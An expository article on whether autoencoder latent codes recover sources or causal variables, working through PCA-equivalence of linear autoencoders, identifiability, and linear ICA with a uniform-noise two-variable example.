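# Can the latent codes of an autoencoder be read as causal variables, and what does ICA-based causal discovery add?

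## Latent codes, sources and causal variables

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. The values in that layer, called the latent code, form a compressed description of the input. Scientists use these codes to look for the factors behind a dataset. If a network can rebuild an image of a handwritten digit from two or three numbers, those numbers may be the quantities that produced the image, or they may be just one of many workable summaries. Independent component analysis (ICA) narrows the choice between summaries by searching for statistically independent quantities behind the observations. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) methods build on ICA to work out which variable causes which.

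### The autoencoder and its loss

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x, made up of d observed variables, into a code z = g(x) of k numbers, and each of those numbers is a latent. The decoder h turns the code back into a reconstruction h(z). Training adjusts the weights of both parts until the reconstruction is as close to the input as they can make it. For continuous data the usual measure is the squared error, added up over the training examples:

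minimise Σ ‖x − h(g(x))‖²

The code appears in this expression only as an intermediate step toward the output. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) split the objective of any representation learning method into a task term, which fixes what information the code must preserve, and a constraint term, which fixes what structure the code must have. A plain autoencoder has a task term but little or no constraint term. In their scheme, causal representation learning (the attempt to recover hidden causal variables from raw observations) differs from traditional representation learning in its constraint term.

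An autoencoder is undercomplete if it has fewer latents than observed variables. Because of this bottleneck, it can reconstruct its input only by exploiting regularities in the data. An autoencoder with more latents than observed variables is overcomplete, and it can reach zero error by copying its input without learning anything about the data. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that overcomplete networks therefore need an extra penalty to stop them from learning the identity function. A common choice is to penalise the total size of the latents, so that only a few are active for any one input.

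Changing one latent of an autoencoder and watching the output is an experiment on the decoder. MIT's *Autoencoders* (2024) recommends this test for inspecting a trained code. It suggests that a good code for images of handwritten digits might consist of the digit's label, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke, but warns that there is "no guarantee" that training will find this one. If raising or lowering one latent tilts the digit and changes nothing else, the latent seems to control the tilt, so it is easy to see why people read such latents as causes. But the test only shows what picture the decoder draws for a given code. It doesn't show what would have appeared on the paper if the writer had held the pen differently.

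### Two models, one dataset

*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) defines a structural causal model as one equation for each variable and a probability distribution for the disturbances. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and its own disturbance, the part that the causes in the model do not determine. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The standard version also requires the disturbances to be independent of one another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) explains that if two disturbances were dependent, some further variable would have to account for the dependence, and the model would have left out a common cause.

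An intervention changes one variable's equation from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. To set x1 to 2, written do(x1 := 2), we replace the equation for x1 with x1 = 2 and work out what the equations now imply. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, use interventions to define causation. One variable causes another if setting the first to two different values can give the second two different distributions.

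Now take two variables and two rival models. In the forward model, x1 causes x2:

x1 = e1, x2 = 0.8 x1 + 0.6 e2

In the reverse model, x2 causes x1:

x2 = e2, x1 = 0.8 x2 + 0.6 e1

Let e1 and e2 be independent Gaussian disturbances with mean 0 and variance 1. Both models then give each variable a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the other variable. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models produce the same data distribution. So does a third model, in which neither variable influences the other and a hidden common cause c, with variance 1, influences both. Each variable in this model equals √0.8 times c plus √0.2 times a disturbance of its own.

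If we observe that x1 is 2, we should expect x2 to be about 1.6, whichever model is true. The models make different predictions if we intervene to set a variable.

| Model | x2 after setting x1 to 2 | x1 after setting x2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | mean 1.6, variance 0.36 | mean 0, variance 1 |
| x2 causes x1 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 1.6, variance 0.36 |
| Hidden common cause | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 |

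Weichwald and Peters construct a similar pair of models. Any sample has the same likelihood under both, so maximising likelihood cannot distinguish them. Which model the fitting procedure returns may depend on the starting values, the optimisation technique or the numerical precision. Weichwald and Peters conclude that the fitted parameters have no causal meaning without further assumptions. The same caution applies to an autoencoder's weights, because training also optimises a measure of fit.

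Statistical dependence in real data can have still more explanations. Mooij and colleagues cite the correlation across countries between the number of breeding storks and the number of human births, for which land area is an obvious common cause. They also list feedback, where each variable influences the other, and selection. With selection, a mechanic who sees only cars that will not start will find that flat batteries and broken starters are statistically related, even if the two faults are independent among cars in general.

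Measuring more variables helps in some cases but does not remove the difficulty. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of three Gaussian variables in a chain, where X causes Y and Y causes W. The reversed chain and a graph in which Y causes both X and W fit the same distribution, but changing X changes W only in the original chain. A larger sample does not help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the distribution that all three graphs share.

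An experiment would decide between such models, provided everyone agrees beforehand which real action counts as which intervention in the model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with an invented dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his next attempt only because the distribution of A doesn't change. Since she rejects every experiment in which it does, her prediction would hold even if B caused A. Agreeing on the action beforehand is fairly easy for the dose of a drug, but much harder for a latent in a network, because no particular action is already associated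 with it.

### Identifiability

The problem with the Gaussian models is that their parameters are not identifiable. A model's parameters are identifiable if two different settings of them never produce the same distribution of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model without this property. A computer simulates coin tosses by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so someone who sees only the tosses cannot tell the two settings apart, however many tosses there are.

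Identifiability is a property of the model, so a better fitting method cannot supply it. It can also be partial. In the coin example, the data do not determine μ, but they do determine the ratio μ/σ, which is enough to predict the next toss. Ni therefore defines identification for a chosen target, which might be a whole graph, the order of the variables or the size of one effect. The data identify the target if it is the same in every model in the class under consideration that fits the distribution. Adding an assumption narrows this class and can make a target identifiable where it was not before, but the reliability of the answer then depends on the assumption.

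### What it can mean to recover the factors

Li and colleagues observe that ordinary and causal representation learning have different standards of success. The phrase "recovering the factors" can refer to at least three such standards. Suppose that a hundred sensors each record a weighted sum of two hidden quantities, x1 and x2, which follow the forward model, where x1 causes x2.

The hundred readings can vary in only two independent directions, so the data lie on a plane inside a hundred-dimensional space. The weakest useful result is to find that plane, or subspace. This is enough to reconstruct every reading without loss, but it doesn't determine the coordinates on the plane. The pairs (x1, x2) and (e1, e2) both work, as do the sum and difference of x1 and x2, because a decoder can adapt its weights to any of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues separate the problem of finding the subspace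 from that of finding the factors within it, because the subspace can be uniquely determined even when the factors can still be rotated.

A stronger result identifies the individual sources, the independent quantities that generate the data. Here those are the disturbances e1 and e2, which ICA is designed to find. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, note that one can double a source and halve its weights in the mixing matrix, the table of numbers that turns sources into observations, without changing the observations. One can also flip a source's sign or renumber the sources if the matrix is adjusted to match. So even when ICA succeeds completely, it recovers the sources only up to order, sign and scale, which is enough for most purposes.

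The causal variables are x1 and x2 themselves, and an arrow connects them. Their correlation is 0.8, so a method that requires independent latents will not recover them. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes ICA, which seeks independent latents, from causal representation learning, which seeks latents that influence one another, and are therefore often dependent, along with the unknown graph that connects them. Under the usual criterion, a method succeeds if it recovers each true variable up to an invertible transformation, with the latents in any order. A weaker criterion, which Li and colleagues regard as often more realistic, requires only that groups of latents match groups of causal variables.

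A code can meet the standard for sources without revealing the causal structure. Schölkopf and colleagues describe an autoencoder whose bottleneck holds the disturbances of a structural causal model. The structural equations turn the disturbances into causal variables, and a further map turns those into observations. When the equations are unknown, the network learns both steps as one, and the causal graph becomes an unspecified part of the decoder. In the hundred-sensor example, a code made of e1 and e2 would be of this kind. The coefficient 0.8 that links x1 to x2 would be mixed with the sensor weights in the decoder. *Structure by Architecture* (2020) similarly describes an autoencoder with independent latents as an encoder that infers drivers from their effects, followed by a decoder that runs in the causal direction. Reconstruction training does not by itself produce such a code. Schölkopf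 and colleagues point out that, for independent samples from one unchanging distribution, infinitely many choices of disturbances account for the same observations.

### The running example

One small system is enough to compare the methods. It keeps the equations of the forward model and drops the Gaussian disturbances:

x1 = e1

x2 = 0.8 x1 + 0.6 e2

Here e1 and e2 are independent and uniform between −√3 and √3 (about −1.73 and 1.73), so each has mean 0 and variance 1. Hyvärinen and Oja use the same two distributions to illustrate ICA. In this example, the sources are e1 and e2, and the mixing matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The observed variables x1 and x2 again have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, but their scatter plot is now an evenly filled parallelogram with sharp edges instead of an elliptical Gaussian cloud. The equations give the true effects of interventions. Setting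 x1 to 1 makes x2 uniform between about −0.24 and 1.84, with a mean of 0.8, and setting x2 to 1 has no effect on x1.

The change from Gaussian to uniform matters because being uncorrelated is different from being independent, though people often confuse the two. Two variables are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero, so that a straight line fitted to predict one from the other is flat. They are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other, which means that their joint density is the product of their separate densities. Independent variables with finite variances are always uncorrelated, but the converse is false, as Hyvärinen and Oja show with four equally likely points, (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The covariance is zero, but if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0.

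The running example contains a case of the same thing. Consider the sum and the difference of the two observed variables:

x1 + x2 = 1.8 e1 + 0.6 e2

x1 − x2 = 0.2 e1 − 0.6 e2

The sum and difference have covariance 1.8 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so they are uncorrelated. But the sum reaches its maximum, about 4.16, only when both disturbances are at their upper limit, and then the difference must be −0.69. When the sum is 0, the difference can lie anywhere between −1.15 and 1.15. Knowing the sum therefore helps predict the difference. It would not help if the disturbances were Gaussian, because uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent.

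A method that uses only variances and covariances misses some of the information in uniform data. It cannot distinguish the sources from a rotated version of them, because rotating uncorrelated variables with unit variance leaves them uncorrelated with unit variance. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) summarizes this point as "uncorrelatedness is weaker than independence". The method also cannot determine causal direction, because two variables of equal variance can have a covariance of 0.8 whichever one is the cause.

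The first question is whether a latent code recovers the subspace, the sources or the causal variables, given the network's shape and the assumptions about the data. The second is what ICA-based causal discovery adds. In the running example, that means asking whether a method that uses only x1 and x2 can identify x1 as the cause, and how far to trust its result when the data are less favourable.

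## What an undercomplete autoencoder recovers

A linear autoencoder is the easiest to analyse. Its encoder multiplies the input x by a k × d matrix W1, and its decoder multiplies the resulting code by a d × k matrix W2, so the reconstruction is W2W1x. When k is smaller than d, we know exactly what this network learns by minimising squared error, and the solution is closely related to principal component analysis (PCA).

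### Linear autoencoders and PCA

PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. A data point's coordinates along these principal directions are its principal components. The directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

Each of the autoencoder's reconstructions is a weighted sum of the k columns of W2, so they all lie in one k-dimensional subspace. The closest point to x in a given subspace is the orthogonal projection of x. If every variable has mean zero, then by Pythagoras the average squared error of these projections is the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace. The error is therefore lowest for the subspace that keeps the most variance, which is the one spanned by the first k principal directions.

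Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, obtained the optimal weights from the singular value decomposition, a matrix factorisation that yields the principal directions. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. The only other points where the gradient is zero are saddle points, from which some change of weights lowers the loss. Poor optimisation therefore does not explain a mismatch between the latents and the sources.

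As long as the decoder is linear, the reconstructions stay in a k-dimensional subspace, so no encoder, linear or nonlinear, can achieve a lower squared error than PCA. Bourlard and Kamp therefore considered nonlinear hidden units useless for this task. *Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA* (2000) argues, however, that trained networks with nonlinear hidden units behave differently from PCA and can outperform it at extracting latents and at classification. The two positions are compatible because Bourlard and Kamp describe the lowest squared error that such a network can reach, and training may not reach that minimum.

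### One latent for two variables

In the running example, x1 causes x2 with a coefficient of 0.8, and an undercomplete autoencoder has room for a single latent. Along a direction at angle θ to the x1 axis, the variance of the data is 1 + 0.8 sin 2θ. It peaks at 1.8 when θ is 45 degrees and bottoms out at 0.2 when θ is −45 degrees. These are the two eigenvalues. Up to scale and sign, the latent is therefore

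z = (x1 + x2)/√2 = (1.8 e1 + 0.6 e2)/√2

It keeps 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90 per cent. The decoder sets both variables to their average, so it reconstructs (1, 0.2) as (0.6, 0.6).

This latent, z, has a correlation of 0.949 with e1 and 0.316 with e2, so it is a blend of the two sources. Since e1 is also x1, the true cause, z has a correlation of 0.949 with x1. It has the same correlation with x2, the effect, because swapping the two variables leaves their covariance matrix unchanged. A researcher who compared z only with x1 might therefore think the network had discovered the cause.

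A latent equal to the true cause, x1, would have a higher loss than one equal to the average of the two variables. If the encoder passed on x1 alone, the best linear decoder would return x1 and 0.8 x1, with a mean squared error of 0.36. The average has an error of 0.2, so further training would move the weights away from the cause.

The solution depends only on covariances, so all three rival Gaussian models (x1 causes x2, x2 causes x1, or a hidden common cause c) lead to the same latent z. In the common-cause model, z has a correlation of 0.943 with c and would be a decent estimate of it. The running example has no common cause, yet the weights are identical. Experimenting on the decoder does not reveal the causal structure either. Raising z by √2 raises both reconstructed variables by 1, whereas in the real system raising x1 by 1 raises x2 by 0.8, and raising x2 does not change x1.

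### Re-coding without changing the loss

With one latent, the only freedom left is its scale and sign. With several, there is much more. Take any invertible matrix C with k rows and k columns, multiply the code by C, and have the decoder undo this with C⁻¹:

(W2C⁻¹)(CW1)x = W2W1x

The reconstructions and the loss are unchanged. Baldi and Hornik note that the hidden units equal the principal components only if C, measured relative to those components, happens to be the identity matrix. They expected gradient descent to produce a rather random-looking C. They thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA, and the main reason the hidden units in those simulations seemed to contribute equally.

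In the hundred-sensor example, several codes with two latents give perfect reconstruction. Suppose three networks have each learned a different one of these codes, and someone treats the latents as causal variables by raising the first by 1 in each network while holding the second fixed.

| Code | Change in x1 | Change in x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |
| e1 and e2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

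Only the second code reproduces the effect of an intervention on x1, and the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer it.

### What weight decay changes

Most practitioners train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which removes part of the freedom. If the encoder multiplies a latent by c and the decoder divides by c, the weights for that latent add to the penalty in proportion to c² + 1/c². That is 2 when c is 1 but about 100 when c is 10, so the penalty discourages such rescaling. Rotating the code leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that with equal penalties on encoder and decoder, C must be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or a reflection.

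Kunin and colleagues started from an earlier paper's theorem that a trained linear autoencoder reveals the principal directions, which should have been impossible because C can be chosen freely. They found in the paper's code that its author had trained with weight decay. The theorem was wrong without that detail, and its author withdrew it. Even with weight decay, the principal directions do not appear in single hidden units and have to be extracted with a singular value decomposition of the decoder matrix. When Kunin and colleagues trained networks with nine latents on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, this procedure gave the principal directions only for the network with separate penalties on encoder and decoder. A penalty on the product W2W1 doesn't restrict C, because changing C doesn't change the product. Training a linear autoencoder to remove noise from its inputs amounts to a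 penalty on the product, so it doesn't restrict C either.

Weight decay also shrinks each principal component and deletes any component whose variance is below the strength of the penalty. In the running example, two latents allow perfect reconstruction without weight decay. If the loss is an average over examples, a penalty of 0.1 leaves about 94 per cent of the first component in the reconstruction but only half of the second. A penalty of 0.2 or more removes the second component, (x1 − x2)/√2, entirely. That component has a correlation of −0.949 with e2, so removing it loses most of the information about e2.

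Unequal penalties can make each hidden unit a principal component. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) penalised every latent by a different amount. The least penalised latent then takes the direction with the most variance, the next least penalised takes the second, and so on, with only the signs left arbitrary. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but rotates very slowly toward the right axes, and this rotation barely changes the loss. Stopping training when the loss levels off may therefore give the right subspace but the wrong axes. Bao and colleagues also devised a faster update rule that acts on the rotation directly.

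### When principal components are sources

Suppose training succeeds and every latent is a principal component. Whether the latents are also the sources depends on the mixing matrix A in x = As. If the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the data is AAᵀ. When the columns of A are at right angles and have different lengths, they point along the eigenvectors of this matrix, and PCA recovers the sources. For example, if x1 = 2s1 + s2 and x2 = 2s1 − s2, the columns are (2, 2) and (1, −1), and the sources can be isolated as x1 + x2 = 4s1 and x1 − x2 = 2s2.

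In the running example, the columns are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6). They meet at an angle of about 51 degrees, so the principal axes, which are always perpendicular, cannot line up with both. More generally, if x1 affects x2 with coefficient b and the disturbance of x2 has a nonzero coefficient c, the columns are (1, b) and (0, c), which are perpendicular only if b is zero. In any linear causal model without loops or hidden common causes whose variables are all observed directly, the columns are all perpendicular only if no variable affects any other, so PCA can recover the disturbances only when the model has no causal structure.

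Principal axes also depend on units. If someone records x2 in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times larger and its variance becomes 100. The first principal component is then almost exactly x2, so a latent that had weighted cause and effect equally becomes a near copy of the effect, although the causal relation is the same.

### Deep autoencoders

A deep autoencoder has nonlinear layers in both its encoder and decoder, so it can fit data that lie on a curved surface and compress far better than PCA. It also has more ways to change the code without changing the reconstructions. Let r be any invertible function of the code. If the encoder outputs r(g(x)) instead of g(x), and the decoder h first applies r⁻¹, every reconstruction stays the same. In the hundred-sensor example, r might turn (x1, x2) into (x1, x2 + x1²), and the decoder would subtract the square again. Raising the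 first latent from 0 to 1 while holding the second at 0 would then lower x2 by 1, although the true effect of x1 on x2 is positive.

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, assume perfect reconstruction to isolate this problem, and conclude that the encoder of a standard autoencoder is "essentially unconstrained". This is a special case of their broader theorem about sequences, such as a video of bouncing balls. If the law of motion m for the true latents is known, one can encode a frame, apply m to the code, decode the result and compare it with the next frame. A re-coding r of the latents passes this test only if applying r and then m gives the same result as applying m and then r. A change from metres to inches can pass, but most ways of warping the code cannot. In an ordinary autoencoder, nothing happens between encoding and decoding, so m is the identity and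 every r passes. The extra constraint in the video case comes from knowing the law of motion, which reconstruction alone does not provide.

### Limits on re-coding in practice

Real networks can represent only some choices of r, and training reaches only some of those. This is why separately trained autoencoders can have similar codes.

The architecture limits the code in one way, because a linear decoder can undo only a linear re-coding. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) shows that if a polynomial decoder has the same degree as the true one and reconstructs the data perfectly, the code matches the true latents up to an affine map, that is, an invertible matrix and a shift. Roughly, a curved re-coding would need a decoder of higher degree to undo it. But the result requires the true process to be a polynomial of known degree, which nobody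 can determine from a set of photographs. Even if this requirement is met, a code containing the sum and difference of x1 and x2 reconstructs the data as well as one containing x1 and x2.

Even stronger restrictions determine the decoder only up to a rotation. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) analyses yes-or-no data in which the probability of each answer depends on a weighted sum of the latents. Under its conditions, any two decoders that fit the distribution equally well become nearly identical, up to a rotation, as the number of observed variables grows.

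Regularisation can have a similar effect in deep networks. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) consider decoders that roughly preserve distances, so that a small step in the code changes the output by a similar amount. Weight decay and other common techniques encourage this property. If two such networks have the same outputs, their codes can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus a small distortion. They also trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits from different starting weights, varying how far the decoders could stretch distances. Pairs with less stretching agreed more closely.

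Nelson and colleagues define agreement between runs separately from accuracy. In the running example, every successful run of the one-latent network finds the same blend of e1 and e2, up to scale and sign, so the runs agree but none isolates e1 or e2. To infer that a deep network's codes also match the true factors up to a rotation, one must assume that the real process behind the data roughly preserves distances too. A white square sliding across a black image meets this condition because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. The assumption is hard to check for most real data, which Nelson and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

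### What the code is good for

A code can contain all the information about the factors even when no single latent corresponds to one. Nelson and colleagues tested autoencoders on synthetic images with known factors. On the Shapes3D dataset, plain autoencoders scored 0.99 out of 1 for explicitness, which measures how fully the code captures the factors, but only 0.34 for modularity, which measures how close each latent comes to encoding just one factor. Applying ICA after training raised modularity to 0.79 and left explicitness at 0.99. These are best-case scores, since the researchers used the known factors to choose among models.

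The number of latents can also be informative. With noiseless readings from the hundred sensors, the error of a linear autoencoder drops to zero at two latents and stays there, whichever code the network learns. The same holds for deep networks as long as their encoders and decoders are reasonably smooth, because a continuous invertible re-coding cannot change the number of dimensions. Without that condition, low error with a small code need not reflect any structure in the data. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) describes an extreme case in which a powerful encoder gives each training example its own number and the decoder looks the example up, so that one latent suffices for any training set. The book adds that this does not happen in practice.

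Baldi and Hornik point out that a linear autoencoder's error on a new case is determined by the distance from that case to the learned subspace. In the running example, that distance never exceeds about 0.98. A new observation of (1.5, −1.5) lies 2.12 from the subspace, so it must have come from a changed system or a faulty measurement, but the error is not enough to identify which equation changed.

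The subspace is also a useful starting point for other methods. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that researchers often reduce the dimension of their data with PCA before applying ICA. Removing too many dimensions is risky because PCA ranks directions by variance, and a source can matter while contributing little variance. Reducing the running example to one latent discards only 10 per cent of the variance in the data, but the remaining latent accounts for just 10 per cent of the variance of e2, and no later step can recover the rest. Keeping both dimensions preserves both sources in full, mixed by an unknown matrix.

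## How linear ICA picks out individual sources

Linear ICA estimates the unknown mixing matrix. Its basic model is

x = As

where x holds n observed variables, s holds n sources with mean 0 and variance 1, and the mixing matrix A is square and invertible. The sources are independent of one another, at most one of them is Gaussian, and there is no noise. In the running example, s is (e1, e2) and A has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Only x is observed, but anyone who finds A can invert it and compute the sources behind every observation.

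### Why Gaussian sources stay mixed

If all n sources are Gaussian, their joint density is

p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2)

The joint density of independent Gaussian sources s with zero mean and unit variance depends only on the length of s. A rotation R preserves length, so the rotated sources Rs have the same density as s and are also independent. The matrix ARᵀ with sources Rs then produces the same data as A with sources s. Hyvärinen and colleagues identify this as the old "factor rotation" problem of factor analysis, which explains observations as mixtures of Gaussian factors.

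Counting parameters also shows that the covariance matrix cannot determine A. For n variables, the covariance matrix contains n(n + 1)/2 different numbers, while A has n² entries. With two variables, that gives three numbers for four unknowns, which leaves one angle undetermined. With a hundred variables, 4,950 angles are undetermined. PCA sets them by choosing perpendicular directions. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, points out that PCA can impose independence only "up to the second order", meaning on variances and covariances. ICA estimates the angles from information in the distribution beyond the covariances. Gaussian data has no such information, so ICA cannot recover the angles from it.

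### The Darmois–Skitovich theorem and Comon's result

In 1953 Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich independently proved the theorem behind ICA. If two weighted sums of independent variables u1, …, uN are independent of each other, then every ui with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant. So two independent, non-constant, non-Gaussian variables cannot have an independent sum and difference.

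Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, outline the proof. It uses the characteristic function Φ(ω) = E[exp(iωu)], which encodes the whole distribution of a variable u. Taking logarithms gives, near the origin,

log Φ_v1(ω1) + log Φ_v2(ω2) = Σ log Φ_ui(ai ω1 + bi ω2)

The left side splits into two terms because v1 and v2 are independent, and the right side splits into N terms because the ui are independent. No term on the left contains both ω1 and ω2, but every ui that appears in both sums contributes a function of both to the right side. These contributions can add up to a function of ω1 plus a function of ω2 only if they are polynomials. By Marcinkiewicz's theorem, only Gaussian variables and constants have a characteristic function that is the exponential of a polynomial. If two variables enter both sums in the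 same proportion, the proof merges them into one and then uses Cramér's theorem, by which a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if every one of them is.

Comon applied the theorem to source separation. Suppose we try some invertible matrix W and compute outputs y = Wx. Since x = As, the outputs are y = Ms with M = WA. For two sources,

y1 = a1 s1 + a2 s2

y2 = b1 s1 + b2 s2

Suppose W makes y1 and y2 independent, and s1 is not Gaussian. The theorem then requires a1b1 = 0, so s1 appears in only one output. If s2 is Gaussian, the theorem does not restrict a2b2, but independent outputs also have zero covariance. For sources of variance 1, this means a1b1 + a2b2 = 0, so a2b2 is also zero. The two sources cannot both be in the same output, because M would then have a row of zeros and would not be invertible. Each output is therefore one source multiplied by a constant.

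With two Gaussian sources, only the covariance condition remains, and every rotation satisfies it. Comon showed that, for any number of sources, the data determine A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns, provided that at most one source is Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda add that making the outputs pairwise independent is enough, as long as the true sources are mutually independent.

Independence is a strong assumption, and researchers have looked for weaker ones. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, study pairwise mean independence, where knowing one source does not change the expected value of another but may change its spread. For example, two stock returns that both vary more in turbulent weeks can satisfy this condition without being independent. Ribot and colleagues prove that A is still identifiable for general sources of this kind, but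 that identifiability fails in general if any one of the conditions is dropped. In their simulations, forcing full independence could make the estimates worse.

Under the weaker assumption, non-Gaussianity is no longer enough to identify the sources. One of their counterexamples is a uniform distribution on a square rotated by 45 degrees. In the running example, this corresponds to replacing the sources with (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 − e2)/√2. These mixtures are also pairwise mean independent, so mean independence cannot distinguish them from e1 and e2. Requiring full independence rules them out because they are dependent.

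### Centre, whiten, rotate

Comon's result identifies the right answer but gives no method for finding it. Most practical algorithms first centre the data by subtracting each variable's mean. In the running example, the means are already zero.

The next step is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the variables uncorrelated with variance 1. One way to do this is to compute the principal components and divide each by its standard deviation:

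z1 = (x1 + x2)/√3.6 = 0.949 e1 + 0.316 e2

z2 = (x1 − x2)/√0.4 = 0.316 e1 − 0.949 e2

Up to the sign of z2, this is the pair (e1, e2) turned by 18.4 degrees. The parallelogram in the original scatter plot has become a tilted square. After whitening, the remaining mixing matrix must be orthogonal, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 angles to find instead of n² entries. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore say that whitening solves half of the ICA problem.

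The last step is to rotate the whitened data until its coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible. This requires a measure of non-Gaussianity, and the classical one is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with standard deviation σ,

kurt(y) = E[(y − E[y])⁴]/σ⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform variable and 3 for a Laplace variable, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. It is only a rough measure of tail weight, as Forré (2026) shows in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. A mixture of 99.9 per cent uniform and 0.1 per cent Laplace data has tails that eventually exceed those of a Gaussian with the same variance, yet its excess kurtosis is about −1.

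Excess kurtosis is useful for ICA because it follows a simple rule when independent sources are mixed. If the sources have variance 1 and the squares of the weights add up to 1, then

kurt(w1 s1 + … + wn sn) = w1⁴ kurt(s1) + … + wn⁴ kurt(sn)

The fourth powers of the weights add up to less than 1 unless a single weight is ±1 and the rest are zero. A mixture of two or more sources therefore has an excess kurtosis closer to zero than that of its most extreme source. An equal mixture of n uniform sources has an excess kurtosis of −1.2/n, which approaches the Gaussian value of zero as n grows. This agrees with the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent variables tend toward a Gaussian. Forré proves that the weights that maximize the mixture's absolute excess kurtosis are exactly those that isolate a source, as long as at least one source has nonzero excess kurtosis.

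In the running example, a coordinate at angle θ from e1 has an excess kurtosis of −0.9 − 0.3 cos 4θ.

| Coordinate | Angle from e1 | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of e1 and e2 | 45° | −0.60 |
| Whitened PCA latent z1 | 18.4° | −0.98 |
| Source e1 | 0° | −1.20 |

Starting from z1, turning toward e1 steadily increases the distance from zero, so a simple search reaches the source.

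FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja present, finds a source's direction without requiring a choice of step size. Its kurtosis version takes a direction w, replaces it with E[z(wᵀz)³] − 3w, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. In terms of the sources, each update cubes every source's weight and multiplies it by that source's excess kurtosis. In z1, the weights of e2 and e1 are in the ratio 1 to 3. The first update changes the ratio to 1 to 27 and the second to 1 to 19,683, which reduces the angle to e1 from 18.4 degrees to 2.1 and then to 0.003. With real data, FastICA can only estimate the expectation in each update, so the sample size limits the final accuracy.

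To find further sources, the algorithm keeps each new direction perpendicular to the previous ones. With two variables, that leaves only one direction. In the original units the two outputs are

y1 = x1, y2 = (x2 − 0.8 x1)/0.6

apart from order and sign. These are e1 and e2, and inverting the equations gives back A. PCA and ICA have used the same two variables, but only ICA has isolated the sources.

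### Other measures of non-Gaussianity

Excess kurtosis can be zero for a variable that is far from Gaussian. Forré gives the example of a three-valued variable, which can be scaled to take the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If every source had this distribution, A would be identifiable by Comon's result, but every direction would score equally well in a search based on kurtosis.

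A more common problem is that kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. Suppose 1,000 readings of a unit-variance uniform source have an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and a recording error changes one of them to 10. That value adds 10,000 to the sum of fourth powers and raises the excess kurtosis to about 6.7. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as log cosh y. The same error adds only about 9.3 to the sum of log cosh y, but it still affects the result because it raises the variance used for whitening by about 10 per cent.

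Such functions approximate negentropy, the gap between a variable's entropy and that of a Gaussian with the same variance. Since the Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance, negentropy is zero only for a Gaussian. In the running example, it is 0.176 for each source but only 0.062 for z1, using natural logarithms. Hyvärinen and Oja regard it as close to ideal in theory but hard to compute, because it requires estimating the whole density. Negentropy also connects non-Gaussianity with independence. Comon defined ICA as a search for the linear transformation whose outputs are least dependent, as measured by mutual information. For uncorrelated outputs with variance 1, minimising mutual information is the same as maximising the sum of their negentropies.

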